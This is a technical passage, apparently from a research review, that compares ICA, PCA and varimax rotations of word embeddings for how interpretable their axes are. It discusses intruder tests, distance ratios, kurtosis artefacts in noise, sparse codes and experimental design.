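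ICA can also find the same pattern repeatedly when that pattern has nothing to do with meaning. Musil and Mareček averaged BERT's embeddings over all occurrences of each word fragment, then averaged the fragment embeddings to represent whole words. Most of the resulting components grouped words that contained the same fragment, often a short one with no meaning of its own. BERT splits words the same way every time, so these components would probably recur across runs.

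An axis may be readable even if it doesn't recur across runs. If one run has separate axes for tennis and football and another has one for ball games in general, a judge could name all three, but the general axis would correlate only moderately with the other two. Recurrence is best reported separately, next to the readability score of the same axes.

### Finding structure in noise

ICA searches a huge number of directions for the least Gaussian ones, and some directions look non-Gaussian by chance. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied what such a search can find in pure Gaussian noise. The answer depends on the ratio of dimensions to data points. If the ratio grows without limit, almost any distribution can be found along some direction. If it approaches a fixed positive number, only some non-Gaussian shapes are possible, and if it shrinks to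 zero, every direction looks Gaussian. They name ICA as one of the methods affected.

*Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) restates that in the middle case, with a fixed ratio, noise does have non-Gaussian projections, but their distance from a Gaussian has an upper limit.

Yamagiwa and colleagues cite the warning and reply that the ratio in their comparison of languages is 300/50,000 = 0.006, too small to produce much false structure. They add that matching axes in seven languages are unlikely to arise by chance. Both points are good, and together they make it very likely that the heavy tails are real.

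The reply works less well for methods based on fourth powers, including varimax. In noise with 300 dimensions, a typical word lies about $\sqrt{300} \approx 17.3$ from the origin. Point an axis straight at one such word, and that word alone adds

$$\frac{d^2}{n} = \frac{300^2}{50{,}000} = 1.8$$

to the axis's kurtosis, which rises from 3 to about 4.8. The other 49,999 words still follow a bell curve, so the distribution as a whole looks Gaussian, just as Bickel and colleagues' theorem requires. The kurtosis is misleading all the same. What matters for it is $d^2/n$, and this can be large when $d/n$ is tiny. For the BERT embeddings that Yamagiwa and colleagues also analysed, with 768 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, $d/n$ is 0.008 but $d^2/n$ is 5.9.

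Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, prove a matching result for data that do consist of independent sources. Choosing the direction with the highest sample kurtosis finds a true source when $n$ is much larger than $d^2$ and fails when $n$ is much smaller. An embedding of 50,000 words in 300 dimensions falls between these cases, as it does in Han and Zhang's result for varimax, so the outcome is uncertain. The theorem assumes that the kurtosis of the sources stays within fixed limits. Strong signals make sources easier to find, and the English ICA axes have a median excess kurtosis of 30, far above the 1.8 that a single word would produce in noise.

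Varimax is much more sensitive than log-cosh ICA to single extreme words, so it may fit some of its axes to them where ICA does not. This would lower varimax's scores for a reason unrelated to the meaning of the other words. *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (Särelä and Vigário, 2003) describes such false components in recordings of brain activity. They look like isolated spikes and appear when there are too few samples or too much noise.

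Two checks take little compute. The first is to run every method on a matrix of Gaussian random numbers the same size as the embedding and measure the kurtosis of the resulting axes. The second is to fit the rotation on half of the words and measure the kurtosis on the other half. An axis that points at one odd word loses its heavy tail on the other half, while an axis for food or surnames keeps it.

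Reducing the number of dimensions before the search should also help. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) shows that false minima get deeper as the search covers more dimensions. The search in that paper is for unusually low kurtosis, whereas word embeddings have unusually high kurtosis, so the result supports the advice only by analogy.

### How to report the uncertainty

Yamagiwa and colleagues averaged their distance ratios over ten draws of intruders. This steadies the average, but the spread between draws measures only the luck of the intruders. For a claim about ICA in general, the other levels count too. In the simplest case, with $T$ trained embeddings, $F$ fits of each, $A$ axes per fit and $I$ intruders per axis, the variance of the average score is

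$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{TF} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{TFA} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{TFAI},$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation that one level contributes. Take invented values of 0.05 for embeddings, 0.02 for fits, 0.5 for axes and 0.3 for intruders. One embedding, one fit, 300 axes and ten intruders give a standard error of 0.061. With 100 intruders per axis it is still 0.061, but with five embeddings it falls to 0.027. (The formula is slightly optimistic, because axes that recur in every fit do not count as new ones.)

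Within one fit, the axis is the right unit to sample, because answers about the same axis are not independent, and neither are its two ends. The 1,024 ends of 512 axes therefore carry less information than 1,024 separate axes would. A bootstrap accounts for this by drawing 512 axes at random with replacement, keeping all the answers for each, recomputing the average, and repeating this a few thousand times. If the same people judged every axis, the bootstrap should also resample judges to account for differences between them.

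Intruders can be paired across methods, even though the axes can't be. PCA axis 17 doesn't correspond to ICA axis 17, but both can be tested with the same intruder if it ranks low on both. An unusually remote word then raises both scores, and its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the random choice of intruders gives each method's average score a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two independent averages has a standard deviation of 0.028. If the paired averages have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference drops to 0.013.

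Researchers who fit ICA several times may also be tempted to publish only the best result. They should instead report the average and range over all fits, and give varimax the same number of starts.

Very different sets of axes can have the same average score. An average distance ratio of 1.57 could mean that all 300 axes score about 1.57 and are moderately readable, or that 150 excellent axes score 2.14 and 150 useless ones score 1, which is no better than chance. A histogram of the scores for each method takes little space and shows which is the case.

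### Which axes to include

Averaging over all axes hurts PCA most. Its leading components often have a clear meaning, as Zobnin found, but the late ones have nearly equal variances and arbitrary directions. ICA also has unreadable components, though apparently fewer. In an invented example that reproduces the published averages of 1.13 for PCA and 1.57 for ICA, the 50 principal components with the most variance score 1.60 and the other 250 score 1.04, while the 100 most skewed ICA axes score 2.30 and the other 200 score 1.20. With these scores, the choice of axes can reverse the ranking.

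| Axes compared | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 1.13 | 1.57 |
| 50 with the most variance (PCA), 50 at random (ICA) | 1.60 | 1.57 |
| 50 with the most variance (PCA), 50 most skewed (ICA) | 1.60 | 2.30 |

The second row is unfair to ICA because the best axes are selected only for PCA. The third is also unfair, even though each method uses its customary order, because skewness favours axes with a long tail at one end, and a long tail by itself raises the distance ratio. Variance can't be used as a common order on whitened data because it is 1 on every axis.

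A cleaner comparison keeps only the first $m$ principal components and rotates them with varimax and ICA. All three methods then describe the same $m$-dimensional space with the same number of axes, and PCA's result no longer includes hundreds of late components. Repeating this for 50, 100 and 300 components shows whether ICA leads at every size or only when the late components are included. Small values of $m$ discard any meaning that lies in directions of low variance. The many readable axes that ICA finds in the full space suggest that these directions hold a good deal of meaning.

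Researchers can compare only the best axes of each method if they select those axes by their scores on one set of intruders and compare them on another. Otherwise the method with the noisiest scores gains the most, because more of its selected axes will have scored well by chance.

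## Separating sparsity, rotation and choice of test

Even if ICA's lead replicates consistently, it could come from heavy tails, a better choice of directions or a test that happens to suit ICA. Most published comparisons change two or three of these at once. To tell them apart, a researcher needs sets of axes that differ in one respect at a time and at least two tests that work in different ways.

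### Seven versions of one embedding

The experiment starts from one whitened matrix $Z$, for example with 50,000 words and 300 axes. The first five versions are rotations of $Z$, and the last two change the values as well.

| Version | How to make it |
|---|---|
| Random rotation | Multiply $Z$ by a random orthogonal matrix, and repeat with 20 or more such matrices |
| PCA | Use $Z$ as it is |
| Varimax | Maximise the sum of fourth powers, from several random starts |
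| ICA with kurtosis | Maximise the sum of squared excess kurtosis |
| ICA with log-cosh | Maximise the log-cosh contrast |
| Thresholded ICA | Take the log-cosh axes and set small values to zero |
| Sparse overcomplete code | Learn a code with more axes than the embedding, say 3,000, and mostly zeros |

In every version, the researcher flips each axis so that its longer tail is positive, and draws intruders from one common pool. An outside judge, either a group of people or a language model checked against people, then looks for the intruder among the top words. The second score is the distance ratio. The researcher measures all distances in the same space, preferably a second embedding trained on different text.

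| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| Random rotation and PCA | The axes follow the directions of greatest variance |
| PCA and varimax | A search for heavy tails |
| Varimax and kurtosis ICA | Mainly the search algorithm |
| Kurtosis ICA and log-cosh ICA | How much a few extreme words count |
| Log-cosh ICA and thresholded ICA | Exact zeros |
| Thresholded ICA and the overcomplete code | The number of axes and how the zeros arise |

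Varimax and kurtosis ICA can disagree slightly even after a perfect search. Varimax maximises the sum of the axes' excess kurtosis, while kurtosis ICA maximises the sum of the squared values, which favours uneven results. For example, two axes with excess kurtosis of 30 each have a sum of 60 and a sum of squares of 1,800, while axes with 50 and 5 have a sum of 55 and a sum of squares of 2,525. Varimax therefore selects the first pair and kurtosis ICA selects the second. If every axis has positive excess kurtosis, kurtosis ICA without squaring has the same optimum as varimax, so any remaining gap comes from the search.

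Thresholding leaves the top five words of an axis unchanged, so a judge who sees the same intruders gets the same questions. Exact zeros therefore cannot make an axis more readable in a top-word test, but they can raise the distance ratio if the distances come from the thresholded vectors. For example, if the top words share the value 10 on one of 300 whitened axes and have independent normal values on the others, the ratio is about 1.08. Setting every value between −2 and 2 to zero removes about three quarters of the variance on the other axes and raises the ratio to 1.28.

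### Why the baseline should be a random rotation

PCA is a poor baseline because its axes are not arbitrary. The first few correlate with broad properties such as word frequency, and a method could outscore PCA just by avoiding them. A random rotation does have arbitrary axes, so its score shows how well a method would do on the test by chance.

It also shows how much of the heavy tails comes from the lengths of the word vectors. Averaged over all directions, a word at distance $\lVert z_i\rVert$ from the origin has a fourth power of $3\lVert z_i\rVert^4/(d(d+2))$. The expected kurtosis of a random axis is therefore

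$$\frac{3}{d(d+2)}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i\rVert^4 .$$

In a whitened embedding, the average kurtosis over all directions is almost exactly 3, as for a normal distribution, if all word vectors have the same length. If half the vectors have a squared length of 150 and the other half 450, it is about 3.7 in 300 dimensions. Only the kurtosis above this average depends on where the axes point. Liu and Han divided every activation by its length before measuring kurtosis, and the activations along the 32,768 random directions they drew for each layer were close to Gaussian.

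Yamagiwa and colleagues' ZCA axes are a reasonable stand-in for a random rotation, which they did not score. This is because ZCA axes stay close to the original axes, and the original axes did no better than random directions in Cunningham and colleagues' test.

### Matching axes on kurtosis

Comparing the average scores of two methods cannot show whether ICA finds better directions or only heavier tails. To help separate the two, a researcher can pair ICA axes with axes from another method that have nearly the same kurtosis, leave out ICA axes without a match, and average the difference in the judges' accuracy over the pairs. If ICA's lead disappears after matching, heavier tails probably explain the original lead.

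Matching axes on kurtosis alone is imprecise. Among 50,000 words, a single word with the value 35 adds 30 to an axis's kurtosis, and so do 300 words with the value 8.4. The first axis may have one odd word at the top followed by ordinary ones, while the second may have hundreds of words about cooking. Matched axes should therefore also have similar average values for their top five words. This removes most of the direct advantage that heavy tails give in the distance ratio.

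It is harder to find PCA or random axes to match with the ICA axes, because few have tails as heavy. One solution is to construct matches by pointing each axis at a single word. A word at distance 35 from the origin, about twice the typical distance, gives its axis an excess kurtosis of about 30, the median for the English ICA axes. The top words on such an axis are the chosen word and words that lie in a similar direction. Şenel and colleagues used much the same kind of axis, built from random words, and it raised their category score.

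These single-word axes are a demanding control for ICA. If judges find intruders on them as often as on ICA axes with equal tails, then pointing at almost any tight neighbourhood of words is enough to make an axis readable. If judges find intruders more often on the ICA axes, those axes probably follow larger groups of related words, which an axis based on a randomly chosen word tends to miss.

### What lies between varimax and ICA

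Yamagiwa and colleagues' distance ratios come closest to this design, because their axes are all rotations of one whitened matrix. The ratios are 1.13 for PCA, 1.26 for varimax and 1.57 for ICA. Varimax's gain over PCA is therefore 0.13, or 30% of ICA's gain of 0.44. The remaining gap of 0.31 between varimax and ICA is surprising, because on whitened data both methods look for heavy-tailed axes.

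Part of the gap may come from the signs of the varimax axes and from an unfinished varimax search. Judging by Park and colleagues' results, correcting the signs could add about 0.20 to the varimax score. A longer search might add another 0.13, the amount ICA gained after its first 100 iterations. Together they would add 0.33, slightly more than the whole gap. The actual total may differ because both estimates come from other axes, but the distance ratios alone can't show that ICA beats a carefully run varimax.

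The rest could come from the contrast function. Varimax uses fourth powers, which give long vectors much more weight. Moving a word from an equal split between two axes onto one axis adds 1.28 million to the varimax sum if the word lies 40 from the origin, but only 45,000 if it lies at the typical distance of 17.3. Aligning one such long vector with an axis therefore raises the sum as much as aligning 28 ordinary ones. Log-cosh grows much more slowly, so ordinary words have more influence on the ICA solution.

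### Keeping only the largest values of each word

Another experiment by Yamagiwa and colleagues avoids the problem of signs, because flipping an axis doesn't change the results. For each word, they kept the $k$ values farthest from zero, set the rest to zero, and tested the resulting embeddings on analogy and similarity tasks. They counted an analogy answer as correct if the right word was among the ten nearest candidates. For the similarity tasks, they correlated the cosines with human ratings. The experiment doesn't use top-word lists or intruders.

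| Task and number of values kept | ZCA | PCA | Varimax | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies, 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Analogies, 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Analogies, 100 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Analogies, all 300 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Similarity, 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Similarity, 10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Similarity, 100 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
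| Similarity, all 300 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With ten values per word, ICA keeps 80% of the full similarity score and 69% of the full analogy score, while PCA keeps 44% and 24%. This is good evidence that words are approximately sparse on ICA axes. The other 290 values are not zero and still carry some information, but much less than they do on PCA axes.

The methods barely differ at 100 values because that many would be enough on almost any axes. If a word's 300 values follow a normal distribution, the ten largest in magnitude account for about 21% of its squared length, and the 100 largest for about 82%.

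The average also doesn't show what kind of information the large values contain. On WordSim-353, ten ICA values give a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.71 for all 300. On the stricter SimLex-999, they give only 0.14, compared with 0.26 for all 300, and PCA does almost as well with 0.13. Accuracy with ten ICA values is 90% on analogies about the capitals of common countries but only 2% on those that turn adjectives into adverbs. The largest ICA values seem to contain mainly a word's topic, which is also what a list of five top words shows best.

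ICA's lead over varimax in this test can't come from the signs, so the two sets of axes must differ. Yet a completed varimax search makes the rows as concentrated as possible, measured by the sum of fourth powers. Either the search stopped too early, or fourth powers are a poor measure of how concentrated an ordinary word's row is. Comparing the sum of fourth powers on the two sets of axes would show which.

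Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the test without whitening, choosing the best of the four factor rotations for each task and each number of values. With ten values, ICA still led by 0.41 to 0.29 on analogies and by 0.39 to 0.34 on similarity. These smaller leads are fairly convincing, because the selection favoured the factor rotations. In the whitened version, the word weighting may have helped ICA, because Yamagiwa and colleagues tuned it on ICA axes alone, using this same test.

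A simple way to compare tests with different scales is to calculate how much of the gap between the baseline and ICA each method closes. If $b$ is the baseline score and $s_{\mathrm{ICA}}$ is ICA's score, a method with score $s$ closes a share $(s-b)/(s_{\mathrm{ICA}}-b)$ of the gap. With ZCA as the baseline, the published scores give these shares.

| Test | PCA | Varimax |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio | 17% | 42% |
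| Analogies, ten values kept | 11% | 30% |
| Similarity, ten values kept | 16% | 53% |

The two tests give fairly similar results. PCA achieves little of ICA's gain, and varimax achieves between a third and a half of it. This makes it less likely that the distance ratio alone produced the ranking, although both tests give higher scores to axes on which a few values are very large.

### Sparse codes: people and distances disagree

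If sparsity makes axes readable, a code with exact zeros should do particularly well. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, learned such codes from four existing embeddings. They approximated each embedding $x$ as $Da$, where the columns of $D$ form a dictionary of directions and $a$ contains the new values of the word. Their method chooses $D$ and the codes to minimise

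$$\sum_{i}\left(\lVert x_i-Da_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a_i\rVert_1\right)+\tau\lVert D\rVert^2 .$$

The $\lambda$ term penalises the sum of absolute values in each code, which pushes many of those values to exactly zero. The skip-gram code has 3,000 axes and 92% zeros, so a word has about 240 nonzero values, nearly as many as the 300 in the original embedding. The code is sparse because it spreads these values over ten times as many axes.

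Three people looked for an intruder among the top four words of each axis and found it 71% of the time for the sparse codes and 57% for the original embeddings. (In the paper's text, this is described as a rise in agreement between judges, but in its table these figures are accuracy. Agreement rose from 70% to 77%.) With only 100 questions for each type, the 14-point difference is two to four standard errors, depending on how independent the judges' answers were.

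Park and colleagues applied the same method with the same settings to their own embeddings, and their distance ratios point the other way.

| | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Sparse code | 1.089 | 1.050 |
| Sparse code without negative values | 1.081 | 1.074 |

The choice of axes could partly explain the conflict. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 axes with the highest variance in each embedding or code. For skip-gram, that is 8% of the original axes but less than 1% of the sparse ones. Park and colleagues averaged over all 3,000 sparse axes. If the highest-variance axes of a sparse code are its most readable, the people in Faruqui's test saw axes that were more readable than the rest of the code.

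The distances could be another reason. Park and colleagues use the cosine distance between two words but do not specify whether, for the sparse codes, they measured it in the original space or in the space of the codes. The second seems more likely, since they also computed cosines between the codes for the word-similarity task. Their published source code should show which they used.

Distances between codes can badly overstate how far apart two words are. Suppose a dictionary has two directions 10 degrees apart, and the code for *beer* uses only the first while the code for *ale* uses only the second. The words' approximated embeddings have a cosine of 0.98, but their codes have a cosine of 0. A dictionary with ten times as many directions as dimensions is likely to contain many directions close together.

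The published drop in the distance ratio from 1.258 to 1.089 could reflect a general shrinking of the cosines rather than less coherent lists of words. If the intruder is at right angles to the top words and these have an average cosine of 0.2 with one another, the ratio is 1.25. Halving all the cosines lowers it to 1.11. The similarity task does not rule out such shrinking. The sparse codes correlated slightly better with human ratings than the original embeddings did (0.390 against 0.374), but this was a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the cosines, and halving them all leaves that order unchanged.

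To settle the conflict, a researcher could take the top words from the sparse axes, measure their distances in the original embedding, and have people judge a random sample of axes from both the sparse and original embeddings. The result wouldn't affect the distance ratios for PCA, varimax and ICA, because a rotation leaves distances unchanged.

Faruqui and colleagues also tried thresholding. In one version, following Guo and colleagues (2014), they replaced values above the average positive value with 1, values below the average negative value with −1, and the rest with 0. Averaged over seven language tasks, this scored 69.8, compared with 71.0 for the original embeddings and 75.2 for the learned codes. Zeros alone evidently did not produce the learned codes' improvement on these tasks. People did not judge the thresholded versions. This method would leave no unique list of top words to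 show them, because it sets all the largest values on an axis to 1.

### Whether the axes need to be independent

ICA makes its axes as independent as it can, so independence might be the reason they are readable. Oyama and colleagues show that some dependence remains. Their measure of overlap, which is 1 for independent axes, is 1.93 for an axis about dishes and one about beer, and 2.12 for an axis about organs and one about mental disorders. It is 0.99 for the dishes axis and one whose top words are *statesman*, *astronomer* and *philosopher*.

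The food and beer axes are easy to read despite their overlap, so an axis can have a clear meaning without being independent of all the others. Oyama and colleagues used the overlaps to group related ICA axes, then replaced each group with its average. With 20 groups, the resulting embeddings had an average correlation of 0.23 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.17 for random groups of ICA axes. Grouping PCA axes the same way hardly helped (0.17 against 0.16). Some of the dependence that ICA leaves is therefore a real relationship between topics, and removing it completely might have to break up topics that people consider natural.

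The sum of this overlap measure over all pairs of axes equals varimax's row term divided by the number of words. Any rotation that raises the total kurtosis lowers the total overlap by the same amount, so a completed varimax search leaves less of this overlap than any other rotation, including ICA. If ICA still produced more readable axes than such a varimax solution, low overlap of this kind could not be the reason.

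Because total kurtosis and total overlap are linked, no experiment with rotations can change them separately. A defender of independence could fairly object that fourth powers depend too much on a few long vectors and that true independence involves more than products of squares, since ICA with log-cosh uses a different approximation. Within one set of ICA axes, a researcher can still check whether those that overlap least with the others are also the easiest to read. Oyama and colleagues already have both measurements. They scored each axis with a distance ratio based on the farthest of 100 intruders, but used the scores only to choose 150 axes for a map of related topics.

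### The case for each explanation

The best evidence for sparsity is how much can be done with only a word's ten largest ICA values. But a top-word test doesn't show the small values, so they can't help a judge directly. The concentration may be a side effect of aligning each axis with a group of related words. Very heavy tails don't seem necessary for interpretability either. In Liu and Han's examples from GPT-2, a component for the word "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298 and one for video-game language has 31, and the annotators were highly confident about both. ICA's axes also aren't always about a topic. On one of Oyama and colleagues' axes, the top words are *s*, *and*, *was*, *in* and *by*, and the values mostly follow word frequency.

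Only the rotation can explain why PCA and ICA axes of the same whitened data score differently. A sceptic could answer that ICA's rotation may help only because it produces heavy tails, in which case sparsity and rotation would be the same effect. The best evidence against this comes from comparing languages. Rohe and Zeng describe non-Gaussian data as having "radial streaks", and ICA finds streaks with matching meanings in languages whose embeddings were trained separately. Directions that merely pointed at odd words in one corpus would be unlikely to match in this way. Single-word axes would be a more direct test, since they have heavy tails but involve no search for shared groups.

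The distance ratio is biased towards heavy tails, and the conflicting results on sparse codes show how badly it can disagree with human judgements, though there the distances may have changed too. Two things limit how much of ICA's lead over PCA the choice of test can explain. First, GPT-3.5 saw only words, not their values, and still found far more intruders on ICA axes than on PCA axes. Second, the choice of intruders is unlikely to explain the lead in Yamagiwa and colleagues' experiment. Each intruder had to rank in the top 10% of at least one other axis, and because there were 299 other axes, almost every word met this requirement. Intruders also had to rank in the lower half of the tested axis, but otherwise all four rotations drew them from nearly the same vocabulary.

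The choice of test could explain much more of ICA's lead over varimax. No published intruder test with people or language models includes varimax, and only the distance ratio compares the top words of the two methods. The experiment with shortened embeddings shows that ICA concentrates ordinary words on fewer axes, but not that people would find those axes easier to name. For this pair, the most useful first step is to rerun varimax with corrected signs and a completed search, then give judges the top words from both methods.
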